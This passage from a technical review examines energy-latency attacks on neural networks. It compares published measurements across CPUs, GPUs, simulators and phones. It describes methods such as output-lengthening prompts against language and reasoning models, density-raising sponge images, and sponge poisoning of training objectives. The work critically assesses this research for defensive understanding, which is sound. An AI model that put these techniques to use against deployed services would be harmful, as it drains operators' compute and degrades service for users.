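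For DeepShallow on SVHN, the CPU had the larger maximum on the TX2, but the GPU had the larger maximum on the server. The same reversal appeared with the L∞ version, though the server's two figures were closer, at 233% for the Xeon and 263% for the GTX 1080 Ti. It is therefore not safe to assume that attacks generally affect CPUs more than GPUs, or that they affect both equally.

The figure of 1,496% is probably a measurement error. If latency is a fixed cost plus a part proportional to FLOPs, it can't rise by a larger percentage than the FLOPs do. An attacked image can at most make DeepShallow run all its layers, as the hardest benign images already do. On the TX2's CPU, the fastest benign SVHN image took 0.04 and the slowest 0.27, presumably in seconds, so an attack should raise latency by roughly 600% at most. An increase of 1,496% requires a run at least twice as long as any benign one.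 Another process or a drop in clock speed could have caused that, and the run would appear in the results because the table reports maxima.

RaNet's result is harder to dismiss because its maximum latency increase exceeded its maximum FLOPs increase on all four processors. Its additional stages may take more time per FLOP than its first ones, for example because they launch many small kernels. The unaltered images also suggest this, since the slowest took 42 times as long as the fastest on the TX2's CPU, for six times the FLOPs. But RaNet's mean latency increase was far below its mean FLOPs increase, so any such effect must be concentrated in a few images.

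Energy and latency also rose by different amounts on the GTX 1080 Ti. SkipNet's maximum latency increase was 25% with both the L2 and L∞ versions, but its maximum energy increase was 51% with L2 and 12% with L∞. The maximum latency and energy increases for each version may come from different images, so they can't show how power changed.

From these results, Chen and colleagues conclude that their method is "not sensitive to hardware platforms". The direction of the effect does hold, since all 20 of DeepPerform's mean latency increases on the TX2 are positive. The server results are weaker evidence, because the largest of 1,000 noisy ratios would nearly always exceed 1 even if the attack did nothing. Even without the doubtful 1,496%, the size of the effect clearly varies between processors. BlockDrop's largest slowdown was 133% on one processor and 42% on another.

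An attack's effect also depends on the network's threshold setting. On CIFAR-100, the L2 attack increased DeepShallow's FLOPs by up to 600% at a threshold of 0.3 and up to 200% at 0.7. A comparison between two devices should therefore use the same threshold on both.

### Choosing the worse of two attacks

FLOPs would still be enough for choosing which attack to defend against if ranking attacks by FLOPs gave the same order as ranking them by latency. Chen and colleagues report that DeepPerform increased the TX2's latency or energy use more than ILFO did in 65 of 80 comparisons. The exceptions all involve RaNet or BlockDrop, and the table shows the mean increases for those two networks under L2 perturbations.

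| Network | Attack | FLOPs | CPU latency | GPU latency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RaNet | ILFO | +134% | +72% | +91% |
| RaNet | DeepPerform | +182% | +40% | +51% |
| BlockDrop | ILFO | +48% | +28.7% | +9.3% |
| BlockDrop | DeepPerform | +38% | +17.5% | +9.8% |

On RaNet, DeepPerform added more FLOPs, but ILFO caused nearly twice the delay on both processors. The team attributes such exceptions to system noise and to RaNet's weaker correlation between FLOPs and latency. Noise is a plausible cause, since with L∞ changes DeepPerform caused much more delay than ILFO on both processors (141% against 54% on the CPU). But if noise can reverse a difference this large, the RaNet comparisons that favor DeepPerform are equally uncertain.

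The BlockDrop results don't establish that ILFO and DeepPerform rank differently on a CPU and a GPU. ILFO was worse on the CPU and DeepPerform was worse on the GPU, but the GPU margin was half a percentage point, which is too small to mean anything. With L∞ changes, the two attacks were nearly level on the CPU (25.4% and 25.6%), and DeepPerform was three points ahead on the GPU. Li, Ji and colleagues provide much clearer evidence that ranking two attacks by FLOPs can give the wrong order, using imaginary cars and people added to a traffic-monitoring pipeline.

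### Later attacks and newer hardware

Sometimes the extra work runs on a different machine. *A Panda? No, It's a Sloth* (2020) introduced DeepSloth, an attack that alters images so that the early classifiers in an early-exit network never reach the confidence needed for an early exit. In one test, a small device ran the first part of the network and a remote server ran the rest. According to Gu and colleagues, the attack sent nearly all images to the server and raised average latency to about 11 milliseconds on both datasets, from 0.5 on CIFAR-10 and 7.4 on Tiny ImageNet. Latency rose about 22-fold on CIFAR-10 but only about 1.5-fold on Tiny ImageNet, probably because most Tiny ImageNet images went to the server even without the attack.

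More recent work has turned to token pruning, in which an image model stops processing unimportant patches. *DeSparsify* (2024) measured the hardware cost of an attack that makes such a model keep its patches. With the larger of two limits on the changes to the image, the attack on individual images had these effects:

| | Benign | Under attack | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 12.24 ms | 13.47 ms | 1.10 |
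| Energy | 2,663 mJ | 3,339 mJ | 1.25 |
| GPU memory | 240 Mbit | 347 Mbit | 1.45 |

Average power rose from about 218 to 248 watts, so energy rose by a larger percentage than time. Random changes to the image altered time by less than 1% and energy by 2%, which suggests that the attack's small effect was real. Gu and colleagues report FLOPs increases of 44 to 100% for DeSparsify, depending on the pruning method. If the timed model was in that range, its scaling share was between about 0.1 and 0.2. With the smaller limit on image changes, time rose by only 5%.

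These measurements don't show how a CPU would respond. *Adversarial Efficiency Degradation for Vision Transformer by Exploiting Input-adaptive Optimization* (Goyal, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2026) compares DeSparsify with SlowFormer, which pastes one small patch into every picture. The paper lists the same class of GPU, the Nvidia RTX 3090, for both attacks and notes that the SlowFormer study didn't measure power directly. The paper's own comparison uses FLOPs.

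*MOAT* (2026), by several of the same researchers, also uses FLOPs to evaluate a defence, which resizes, smooths and compresses each image before the network processes it. An attack raised the DeiT-Small model's computation from 3.12 billion FLOPs to 3.98 billion, a ratio of 1.28, and the defence reduced it to 3.26 billion. These counts appear to cover only the network. Smoothing and compressing an image also take time, often on the CPU, so the defence could save FLOPs on the GPU and still increase total latency on some machines.

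*Dynamic Parameterization Is Not Dynamic Inference* (2026) asks that claims about adaptive networks come with evidence of executed depth, FLOPs, latency or throughput. That is a reasonable minimum for showing that a network skips work, but these measures aren't interchangeable as evidence of delay.

Neither of two recent works compares attacks on adaptive networks across devices. *Exploiting Efficiency Vulnerabilities in Dynamic Deep Learning Systems* (Rathnasuriya and Yang, 2025) is credited by Gu and colleagues with showing overheads of 2 to 8 times on early-exit, token-pruning and mixture-of-experts models, but the experiment it reports is a translation attack on a single language model. EVADE, a 2025 study that Gu and colleagues also describe, covers seven hardware platforms, but it concerns object detectors. Its team timed one stage of the detector with artificial workloads on each platform,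 and didn't time every attack on every platform.

The best recent indication of how much hardware matters for token pruning therefore comes from Waseem and Hassan's robot-control model, which was not attacked. In ordinary PyTorch, restoring the model's dropped tokens caused a percentage slowdown eight times as large on one GPU, an A10G, as on another, an H100.

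## Does forcing longer outputs multiply cost by the same factor on every device?

An attack on an adaptive network can at most force it to do one full pass. An attack that lengthens a model's output adds a whole pass for each extra token, so it can multiply computation by 20 or more. The number of passes rises by the same factor on every device. Latency and energy usually rise a great deal too, but by factors that differ between devices, partly because their baselines on benign inputs differ.

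### One pass per token

A language model can process all the tokens of a prompt together in one pass (prefill), but it has to generate its answer one token at a time (decoding). Even a GPU with thousands of idle cores can't start on the tenth token early, because computing it requires the ninth token as input.

Zhan, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing is Free, Speaking is Not*, timed five small vision-language models, which answer questions about images, on a laptop with an Nvidia RTX 3070 GPU. They fitted a straight-line formula for each model:

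latency = p × input tokens + d × output tokens + c.

An output token took 11 to 39 times as long as an input token. If an attack lengthens only the output, the other two terms stay the same, and the formula for the scaling share applies with tokens in place of FLOPs:

latency ratio = 1 + s × (token ratio − 1),

where s is the share of benign latency spent on decoding. The table applies the fitted values to a request with 300 input tokens whose answer an attack lengthens to 1,000 tokens.

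| Model | Benign answer | Token ratio | Benign latency | Latency under attack | Latency ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3-1B | 100 tokens | 10 | 0.58 s | 3.4 s | 5.9 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 100 tokens | 10 | 1.52 s | 12.7 s | 8.4 |
| InternVL3-1B | 3 tokens | 333 | 0.27 s | 3.4 s | 12.5 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 3 tokens | 333 | 0.31 s | 12.7 s | 41 |

Three-token answers are realistic. InternVL3-1B's answers averaged 3 tokens when Zhan and colleagues asked it to name the main object in one word, and 398 when they asked for a description.

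Another device would have different values of p, d and c, and therefore a different s. If decoding takes up nearly all the benign latency on two devices, both latency ratios will be close to the token ratio. The two latency ratios can differ widely when benign answers are short. *Seeing at the Edge* (2026) estimated the corresponding coefficients for energy on two small devices, one with a neural-network accelerator and one with a GPU. It kept the prompt and image fixed, forced answers of 1 to 256 tokens, and fitted a line to the energy.

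The time per token grows slightly as the output gets longer, because each pass also has to process stored values for all earlier tokens. This may be why, in the NMTSloth tests by Chen, Liu and colleagues, CPU latency rose somewhat more than the number of tokens did.

### Sponge examples on three devices

Shumailov and colleagues tested sponge examples on RoBERTa, a text-understanding model derived from BERT, and on several translation models. They ran one input at a time on an Intel Xeon E5-2620 v4 server CPU and an Nvidia GTX 1080 Ti GPU. They also estimated energy with their ASIC simulator, which can't estimate time. The table gives their results for an English-to-German model attacked with sponge examples made for that model.

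| | ASIC simulator | GPU | CPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign energy | 1.4 J | 6.4 J | 23.3 J |
| Energy under attack | 48.4 J | 260 J | 782 J |
| Energy ratio | 35.6 | 40.9 | 33.6 |
| Benign time | – | 0.056 s | 0.52 s |
| Time under attack | – | 2.4 s | 13.6 s |
| Time ratio | – | 43.0 | 26.2 |
| Added delay | – | 2.4 s | 13.1 s |

The energy ratios are fairly close, but the time ratios are not. The CPU has the smaller time ratio and by far the larger added delay. Under attack, a translation service with a five-second deadline would meet it on the GPU but miss it on the CPU, even though the attack multiplied the GPU's time by more. The GPU's ratio is larger because its baseline is so short. The GPU was 9.3 times as fast as the CPU on benign sentences but only 5.6 times as fast on attacked ones.

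That short baseline is also the least certain number in the table. In another experiment, Shumailov and colleagues attacked the same translation model on the GPU and in the simulator and got a much smaller time ratio.

| Experiment | Simulated energy, benign and attacked | Ratio | GPU time, benign and attacked | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison of tasks | 1.57 J, 48.4 J | 30.8 | 0.09 s, 2.09 s | 24.2 |
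| Comparison of devices | 1.36 J, 48.4 J | 35.6 | 0.056 s, 2.41 s | 43.0 |

The simulated energy under attack differed by no more than a thousandth of a joule between the two experiments. In the first, it hardly varied across attacked sentences, whereas the energy for benign sentences varied by about 20%. The attacked translations therefore probably all ran to the same length limit. The simulated ratio of attacked to benign energy rose from 30.8 to 35.6 only because the benign sentences in the second experiment needed less energy.

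The GPU's time ratio changed from 24.2 to 43.0 between experiments, which is more than the difference between the GPU's and CPU's ratios. With the lower GPU figure, the CPU's ratio would have been slightly larger. These measurements show that long outputs slow both processors by a factor of roughly 25 to 45, but not which processor slows by the larger factor.

In the NMTSloth results, the CPU had the larger ratio, unlike in the 43.0 result. *LLMEffiChecker* (Feng, Han and colleagues, 2022) extended that work to nine models, using the same type of Xeon CPU but a newer GPU, the Nvidia A4500. Changing one character or token multiplied latency by 4.2 to 32.5 on the CPU and by 4.3 to 20.7 on the GPU, depending on the model and the kind of change. The two ranges start at nearly the same factor, but the CPU's extends much higher.

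The largest CPU increases in latency and energy equal those of H-NLP, the Helsinki translation model in the NMTSloth tests, so the largest GPU increases probably come from H-NLP too. If so, its latency ratio was nearly the same on the A4500 (20.7) as on the older GTX 1080 Ti (20.5), but its energy ratio was higher on the A4500 (20.7) than on the GTX 1080 Ti (16.3). Feng and colleagues also report that their inputs drained more than 30 times as much battery on mobile devices as normal inputs did.

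### When the output doesn't get longer

RoBERTa classifies a sentence without generating text, so a sponge example can add input tokens but no decoding passes. On CoLA, a benchmark for judging whether sentences are grammatical, sponge examples of 50 characters added only about a hundredth of a second on the GPU. They increased energy use by a larger factor on the GPU than in the ASIC simulator.

Random strings had nearly the same effect as sponge examples on CoLA, but not on translation. The table gives Shumailov and colleagues' ratios relative to natural text of the same length.

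| Task and input | GPU energy | Simulated ASIC energy | GPU time |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA, random string | 1.86 | 1.42 | 1.23 |
| CoLA, sponge example | 2.06 | 1.53 | 1.27 |
| English to German, random string | 1.55 | 1.58 | 1.46 |
| English to German, sponge example | 27.8 | 30.8 | 24.2 |

Unfamiliar spelling, which splits a text into more tokens, therefore accounts for most of the CoLA effect. On the translation model, such spelling raised resource use by only about 50%, and the rest of the increase came from longer output.

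The results for WSC, another understanding test, don't fit this explanation. With 50 characters, GPU time rose by a factor of 20.6, GPU energy by 26.6 and simulated energy by 14.2. Fifty characters can't contain enough extra tokens to explain these increases if the model runs only once. WSC asks which noun a pronoun refers to, so the software may run the model on several candidate nouns, and strange text may produce more candidates.

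### Reusing inputs on other models

An attacker who can't query the target may reuse inputs made for a different model. Shumailov and colleagues took the sponge examples from the English-to-German model above and ran them on three other translation models.

| Target model | GPU time ratio | CPU time ratio | Delay added on GPU | Delay added on CPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to French (2014 data) | 3.27 | 1.95 | 0.12 s | 0.51 s |
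| English to German (2018 data) | 1.64 | 2.38 | 0.16 s | 1.86 s |
| English to Russian (2019 data) | 3.03 | 2.01 | 0.44 s | 2.22 s |

The GPU had the larger time ratio for two of the three targets, and the CPU had the larger ratio for the other. The added delay was 4 to 12 times as large on the CPU as on the GPU for every target. Judged by either time or energy ratios, the 2018 German model would look the most vulnerable of the three on the CPU and the least vulnerable on the GPU. The simulator's energy ratios (2.52, 1.93 and 2.34) ranked the targets in the same order as the GPU's energy ratios.

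Shumailov and colleagues describe sponge examples as transferable across hardware platforms. Every ratio in these tests is above 1, so the direction of the effect transfers, but its size differs between platforms. They tested only one CPU model, one GPU model and one simulated chip, so the results can't show how much the ratio varies among GPUs or among CPUs.

### Tokens as a unit of cost

Many papers on attacks against language models report only token counts. *ReasoningBomb* (2026), which attacks models that write out their reasoning before answering, reports that its prompts produce 6.3 to 6.9 times as many output tokens as benign questions. It also reports an input-to-output ratio of 286.7. Gu and colleagues point out that this is not a cost ratio, because it divides the length of the answer by the length of the attacker's prompt.

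Token count is the right measure of cost for a customer who pays by the token. *OverThink* (2025), which describes another attack on reasoning models, lists prices of $1.50 per million output tokens for GPT-3.5 in 2023 and $270 for GPT-5.5 Pro. At those prices, 10,000 extra tokens cost the customer 1.5 cents or $2.70, regardless of the provider's hardware or how long the answer takes.

Generating a token can take much longer with one model than with another. Generating 1,000 output tokens on the same laptop GPU takes 3.1 seconds with InternVL3-1B and 12.5 seconds with Gemma-3-4B, according to Zhan and colleagues' fitted values. Token counts can therefore stand in for latency when the model and machine are fixed, but not when comparing models.

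Token ratios also depend heavily on settings. If an attack makes a model write until it reaches its limit, then

token ratio = output limit / benign output length.

Gu and colleagues conclude that the factors reported for attacks that force longer outputs depend largely on how the model is deployed. Among the ten most downloaded language models that Feng and colleagues list, the output limit ranges from 50 tokens for GPT-2 to 4,096 for StableBeluga-7B. Normal outputs also vary in length. When Zhan and colleagues asked for descriptions of photographs, the average answer grew from 95 tokens for scenes with a single object to 482 for crowded ones. With a limit of 1,024 tokens, an attack could multiply the output length by at most 10.8 for the simple scenes but only 2.1 for the crowded ones.

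### Reasoning and vision-language models since 2025

Two recent papers report tokens, latency and energy together. *Excessive Reasoning Attack on Reasoning LLMs* (Si, Li and colleagues, 2025) used one Nvidia A100 to test two small reasoning models that DeepSeek had derived from LLaMA and Qwen. It tested each model with greedy decoding, where the model always picks the most probable token, and with sampling, where it picks partly at random. *ChronoPatch* (Xing, Wang and colleagues, 2026) attacked four open vision-language models on Nvidia RTX PRO 6000 GPUs, one input at a time. The ratios below are for school mathematics questions in the first paper and everyday photographs in the second.

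| Attack and model | Token ratio | Latency ratio | Energy ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Si, LLaMA, greedy | 2.47 | 2.47 | 2.72 |
| Si, Qwen, greedy | 3.60 | 3.56 | 3.23 |
| Si, LLaMA, sampling | 2.17 | 2.88 | 2.75 |
| Si, Qwen, sampling | 3.50 | 9.32 | 4.22 |
| Xing, BLIP-Large | 1.48 | 1.48 | 1.41 |
| Xing, LLaVA-v1.5-7B | 1.45 | 1.47 | 1.44 |
| Xing, Qwen3-VL-8B | 2.33 | 2.42 | 2.30 |
| Xing, InternVL3-8B | 4.20 | 3.93 | 3.50 |

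With greedy decoding, which Xing and colleagues also used, latency rose by nearly the same factor as the token count in all six rows. The formula predicts this when decoding takes up most of the benign latency. Xing and colleagues also excluded preprocessing from their timings, which removes a fixed amount of time and brings the latency ratio closer to the token ratio.

The agreement for BLIP-Large may be partly luck. Its benign captions are only about 20 tokens long, and compressing the images as JPEGs, a harmless edit, changed latency by 13% but caption length by only 0.3%.

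The token ratio has to include the final answer as well as the reasoning, because both take time to generate. Si and colleagues emphasise that reasoning became up to nine times as long. For Qwen with greedy decoding, reasoning grew from 169 to 1,531 tokens, but the final answer shrank from 310 to 193. Total output therefore grew from 479 to 1,724 tokens, a factor of 3.6, and latency rose by about the same factor.

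With sampling, Qwen's latency rose 2.7 times as much as its token count. Average power fell from about 237 to 108 watts, so the GPU was probably doing less work per second. Published accuracies such as 75% on 50 questions, which would be 37.5 correct answers, imply more than one sampled answer per question. If the software generated these answers together and waited for the longest, latency would depend on the longest answer while the token count was an average. Si and colleagues don't discuss the discrepancy, so this is only a possible explanation.

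In other attacks, latency rose less than output length, sometimes much less. For VidDoS, an attack on models that answer questions about video, Gu and colleagues report more than 205 times as many tokens but about 15 times the latency. If both figures come from the same test, decoding made up about 7% of the latency on benign inputs, presumably because the model took far longer to process the video than to write a short answer. DrainCode, which targets code generation, made outputs 3 to 10 times as long but raised latency by 85%. In *Multimodal Resource-Exhaustion Attacks on Vision-Language Models via Joint Pixel-Prompt Optimization* (2026), attack inputs reused on other models multiplied output length by 5.15 on average, latency by 4.12 and estimated energy by 3.97.

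Server software could widen this gap. With speculative decoding, a fast method drafts several tokens and the main model checks them in one pass, so the number of passes can be much smaller than the number of tokens. Attacked outputs are often repetitive. In InternVL3's attacked outputs, 66% of four-token sequences were repeats, compared with 8% in benign outputs. Repetitive text is easy to draft correctly, so a server with speculative decoding might slow down by a much smaller factor than the token ratio.

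Commercial services showed the opposite pattern when Xing and colleagues timed them from outside. Latency rose more than tokens on all three.

| Service | Token ratio | Latency ratio |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5 | 1.82 | 2.25 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 1.42 | 1.82 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.38 | 2.29 |

If the time per token were constant, the latency ratio couldn't exceed the token ratio, so something else must have changed, perhaps the load on the servers. The hardware was unknown, as in the earlier test on Microsoft's Azure translator, so these ratios can't be attributed to any particular device.

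Neither Si and colleagues nor Xing and colleagues ran their attacks on a CPU or a second type of GPU. *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, lists separate CPU and GPU latencies for NICGSlowDown, a 2022 attack on image captioning, but its latency and energy figures for newer attacks such as LingoLoop (2025) are not separated by device. Most direct comparisons of a CPU and a GPU under the same output-lengthening attack therefore still use translation models and hardware from several years ago.

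## Does making activations denser cost more on an ordinary CPU or GPU?

A density attack turns zeros in a network's activations into other numbers, without making the network run more blocks or write more tokens. On a CPU or GPU with standard software, this should hardly change latency, and the clearest energy measurement shows an increase of 1.5% on a CPU. Much larger figures, up to 57%, come from simulations of chips that skip zeros.

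### How a chip skips a zero

Suppose four activations are 1.5, −2.0, 0.4 and −0.1. ReLU replaces the negative ones with zero, giving 1.5, 0, 0.4 and 0. The next layer multiplies these by its weights, say 0.2, −0.5, 0.3 and 0.7, and adds the products to get 0.42. Only two of the four multiplications affect the sum. If an attacker changes the image so that the last activation is 0.1 instead of −0.1, three do.

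The usual FLOPs count is four multiplications in both cases, because it depends only on the sizes of the layers. A density attack therefore has a FLOPs ratio of exactly 1. What increases is the number of effective operations, those in which neither number is zero:

effective operations ≈ activation density × all operations.

A zero-skipping chip can also store activations in compressed form, which reduces memory traffic. *Energy-Latency Attacks via Sponge Poisoning* (Cinà, Demontis and colleagues, 2022) describes an early design, Cnvlutin, whose developers found that 44% of operations in the networks they studied involved a zero. Skipping them all would ideally make a chip 1.79 times as fast (1/0.56), but Cnvlutin was 1.37 times as fast on average and halved energy use. Filling in every zero could therefore slow such a chip by a factor of about 1.37. Some ASICs don't exploit sparsity, and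 Shumailov and colleagues mention Google's TPU as an example.

A standard GPU kernel performs the same multiplications for any matrices of a given size, even if many of the values are zero. GPU cores work in groups that carry out the same instruction together, so a core that skipped a zero would usually have to wait for the others. CPU instructions that process several values at once have the same problem. Checking every value for zero also takes time, usually more than skipping scattered zeros would save.

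Recent Nvidia GPUs skip some zeros in the weights rather than in the activations. An A100 can speed up a multiplication if two of every four weights are zero, as Müller and Quiring (2024) note in *The Impact of Uniform Inputs on Activation Sparsity and Energy-Latency Attacks*. An attacker who controls only the input can't undo this speedup, because the weights are the same for every image.

### Sponge images in a simulator

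Shumailov and colleagues made sponge images for seven image classifiers in two ways. A genetic algorithm repeatedly combined and altered the images that produced the densest activations, and L-BFGS used the network's gradients to make the activations larger. The team estimated the energy with their ASIC simulator, which assumes a chip that skips zeros and compresses memory traffic. The table gives the energy increases over natural photographs, calculated from their simulated energies.

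| Network | Genetic algorithm | L-BFGS | If no value were zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | +0.1% | +3.1% | +15% |
| ResNet-50 | +0.2% | +2.6% | +19% |
| ResNet-101 | +0.5% | +2.2% | +19% |
| DenseNet-121 | +1.6% | +3.6% | +32% |
| DenseNet-161 | +1.7% | +2.2% | +41% |
| DenseNet-201 | +2.1% | +1.2% | +34% |
| MobileNetV2 | −0.7% | +2.9% | +22% |

Shumailov and colleagues summarise the result as an increase of 1 to 3%. The last column is a ceiling, which follows from how much energy skipping saves on natural images:

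largest possible energy ratio = energy without skipping / energy with skipping.

In DenseNet-161, at most 81% of activations can be nonzero, because the rest were calculated to be zero for every possible image. Natural photographs already average 75%, and there may be no image that reaches 81%.

The increases are small partly because ReLU produces only some of the values in a network. In ResNet-18, L-BFGS raised the density of ReLU's outputs by 15%, from 0.60 to 0.69, but the density of all values rose by only about 3%, from 0.87 to 0.90. Simulated energy also rose by about 3%.

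An attacker may be able to choose a natural photograph instead of constructing an image. In ResNet-18, photographs of greenhouses and howler monkeys produced the densest activations, and those of wings and spotlights the sparsest. Random noise produced sparser activations than natural photographs did, so an attack's increase in density looks larger when measured against noise than against photographs.

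### The measured test on a CPU

To test whether the effect exists on real hardware, Shumailov and colleagues ran natural, random and sponge images through MobileNet in shuffled order, after a warm-up of about 30,000 images. They compared the energy readings with a Mann-Whitney test, which checks whether readings from one group tend to rank higher than those from another. The test doesn't require the readings to follow a bell curve, so it suits noisy hardware measurements.

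On the CPU, the three groups differed clearly. About 100 readings per group were enough to show this at a stable temperature, and about 300 when the temperature was still changing. Sponge images used 1.5% more energy. The team reports no latency for this test, so the result doesn't show that the CPU became slower.

On the GPU, the standard deviation exceeded 15% and grew as the chip got hotter, and the team could not evaluate the readings. Elsewhere, the paper says that GPU energy readings for normal and sponge images were statistically different and cites this appendix, but the appendix contains no such result. An increase of 1 or 2% on the GPU therefore remains possible.

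The 1.5% also has an unclear baseline. Shumailov and colleagues write that sponge images used 1.5% more energy on a CPU and over 7% more on an ASIC, without specifying more than what. Their simulated energies for MobileNetV2 help to settle the second figure:

| Sponge image made with | Compared with natural images | Compared with random images |
|---|---|---|
| Genetic algorithm | −0.7% | +4.6% |
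| L-BFGS | +2.9% | +8.3% |

The increase exceeds 7% only when L-BFGS images are compared with random ones, so the figure almost certainly uses random noise as its baseline. If the CPU figure does too, the increase over natural photographs would probably be well below 1.5%, because in the simulator only about a third of the difference between random and L-BFGS images lies above the natural average. Natural photographs are the right baseline for a camera that normally records ordinary scenes.

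The CPU may have used more energy because multiplying zeros usually takes less power. The Mann-Whitney test can't confirm this explanation, since it shows only that the groups differ.

### Attempts to repeat the result

Gu and colleagues identify *The SkipSponge Attack* (te Lintelo, Koffas and Picek, 2024) as the study that could not reproduce the original vision results, but they don't say which results it failed to reproduce. The study found an energy increase of at most about 3% on the image classifiers it tested. Shumailov and colleagues had reported a similar increase relative to natural images, so the two studies may disagree less than "could not reproduce" suggests.

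Müller and Quiring wrote their own versions of both attacks and ran them on the same seven networks. The activation densities they obtained were, on average, within about 0.04 of the original results, which supports the claim that an attacker can make activations denser. They did not measure or simulate energy or latency.

They also explain why the attacks work. In these networks, a convolution usually comes first, then batch normalisation, then ReLU. A convolution's filter responds strongly to a particular pattern, such as an edge. A patch of uniform colour contains no pattern, so the responses are all close to zero. Batch normalisation then rescales and shifts each response x:

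output = γ × (x − μ) / √(v + ε) + β,

where μ and v are the mean and variance recorded during training, γ and β are learned numbers, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. If γ is positive, the output is positive whenever x exceeds the threshold

θ = μ − β × √(v + ε) / γ.

Müller and Quiring found that this threshold is more often negative than positive in common networks. Suppose it is −0.2. If a flat image produces responses between −0.1 and 0.1, ReLU keeps them all because they exceed the threshold. If a detailed image produces responses spread evenly from −2 to 2, ReLU keeps only 55% of them.

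Müller and Quiring filled images with nearly uniform colour, varying the pixels just enough to make each image different. These images raised the density of ReLU's outputs by 10 to 20% compared with natural photographs, depending on the network. In ResNet-18, density rose from 0.592 to 0.710, slightly more than with either older attack. Making a nearly uniform image took practically no time, whereas the genetic algorithm took between 25 and 106 minutes to make a sponge image.

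The extra energy a flat image would use on a zero-skipping chip is uncertain. In the older simulation of ResNet-18, a 0.09 increase in activation density came with 3.1% more energy use. At the same rate, the flat images would use about 4% more. On an ordinary GPU, they might save energy, because a flat image makes neighbouring activations similar and repeated values take less power to multiply.

### Poisoned models

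An attacker who can influence training has more control, because the weights affect every layer. In the sponge poisoning attack by Cinà and colleagues, some training steps reward the network for having more nonzero activations as well as for correct answers. The training objective is

loss on all training images − λ × (approximate number of nonzero activations on the attacker's images),

where λ sets the strength of the attack. The number of nonzero values changes in jumps, which gradient-based training can't handle. Cinà and colleagues therefore replaced the count with a smooth approximation, in which each activation a contributes a² / (a² + σ). With a small σ, this is 0 for a zero and close to 1 for almost anything else. When they rewarded large activations instead, as L-BFGS does, the activations grew but their number mostly didn't, and simulated energy hardly rose or even fell.

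They trained two classifiers on small images of objects (CIFAR-10), traffic signs (GTSRB) and celebrities' faces (CelebA). The table gives the results of their stronger attack when the attacker controlled 15% of the training updates. All the energy figures come from Shumailov and colleagues' simulator.

| Images and network | Energy as a share of a chip without skipping: clean | Poisoned | Energy ratio | Largest possible ratio |
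|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 75% | 92% | 1.23 | 1.34 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG16 | 69% | 89% | 1.30 | 1.45 |
| GTSRB, ResNet-18 | 77% | 97% | 1.26 | 1.30 |
| GTSRB, VGG16 | 71% | 96% | 1.35 | 1.41 |
| CelebA, ResNet-18 | 67% | 98% | 1.46 | 1.49 |
| CelebA, VGG16 | 63% | 98% | 1.57 | 1.59 |

The attack removed nearly all the savings from zero-skipping on the faces, while accuracy rose slightly. An attacker who controlled only 5% of the updates achieved almost the same ratios. A version that disturbed training less had ratios from 1.12 to 1.54.

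Cinà and colleagues evaluated only accuracy and simulated energy, although their paper has "latency" in its title. They argue that a chip forced to do more multiplications would also take longer, which is reasonable if the chip saves time by skipping multiplications by zero. A chip that only switches its multipliers off for zeros would save energy but no time, so the attack wouldn't slow it down.

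SkipSponge changes a model after training. It alters the biases, the constants that a layer adds to its sums, so that fewer values fall below zero. Gu and colleagues report that it increased energy by 1.4 to 13.1%, depending on the model and dataset, and needed less than 1% of the training data. They label the sponge poisoning figures as simulated but don't say how the SkipSponge figures were obtained. Te Lintelo and colleagues describe sponge attacks as targeting hardware accelerators, so the SkipSponge figures probably came from a simulator rather than from measurements on a CPU or GPU.

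The simulations suggest that, on chips that skip zero activations, a sponge image increases energy use by a few percent and a poisoned model by perhaps 10 to 60%. The exact percentages depend on the simulator's energy figures, which date from 2014.

### Phones

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Energy-Latency Attacks to On-Device Neural Networks via Sponge Poisoning*, tested poisoned models on two phones, one with a Snapdragon 8 Gen 1, then Qualcomm's latest processor, and one with the older Snapdragon 845. An app classified CIFAR-10 images for 100 rounds with the phone in flight mode and the screen dimmed. They recorded the displayed battery level before and after, and sampled the battery's voltage and current during the run.

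The displayed battery level suggests a substantial effect on the newer phone. It fell by 16 percentage points with the clean version of MobileNetV3, a small image classifier designed for phones, and by 21 with the most strongly poisoned version. For MobileNetV2, the figures were 16 and 20. The logged power and time suggest something different. The table excludes the first ten rounds, which Wang and colleagues recorded separately because the phone had not yet heated up.

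| Model on Snapdragon 8 Gen 1 | Battery used | Time | Average power | Energy (power × time) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV3, clean | 16 points | 2,229 s | 6.32 W | 14.1 kJ |
| MobileNetV3, poisoned | 21 points | 2,033 s | 7.08 W | 14.4 kJ |
| MobileNetV2, clean | 16 points | 1,620 s | 6.99 W | 11.3 kJ |
| MobileNetV2, poisoned | 20 points | 1,626 s | 6.89 W | 11.2 kJ |

By this calculation, poisoning raised the energy by about 2% for MobileNetV3 and lowered it by about 1% for MobileNetV2. Including the first ten rounds hardly changes either figure. The poisoned MobileNetV3 drew 12% more power but finished 9% sooner, which may reflect how hot the phone was and how far it throttled. A more weakly poisoned version used 4% less energy than the clean model.

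The displayed battery level is probably less reliable than the logged values. It fell by 16 points in both the clean MobileNetV2 run and the clean MobileNetV3 run, although the MobileNetV2 run used a fifth less logged energy. The logged current also implies that the clean MobileNetV3 run used about 23% of the battery's rated capacity. The logged values have errors too, since the app sampled the battery only once per 100 images, but they give little support for an increase of a quarter or more.

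On the Snapdragon 845, the displayed battery level fell by two or three percentage points more for poisoned models in most runs, while the logged energy changed by less than 1% in the main comparisons. Wang and colleagues consider these results inconclusive. They suggest that newer phones are more vulnerable because their accelerators are more advanced, but they didn't show that either Snapdragon skips zero activations. Their evidence that phone chips skip zeros concerns the Samsung Exynos 9820, which ran more than three times as fast when 75% of the weights were zero, but an attacked image can't change the weights.

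### Software that skips zeros on ordinary hardware

A GPU without zero-skipping circuits can still benefit from zeros if it runs a kernel written to skip them. Such kernels have made networks up to 1.6 times as fast on an Nvidia A6000, a workstation card. They suit language models that generate one token at a time, because most of the running time is then spent reading weights from memory. Each activation is multiplied by its own column of weights, so the kernel doesn't need to read the column if the activation is zero.

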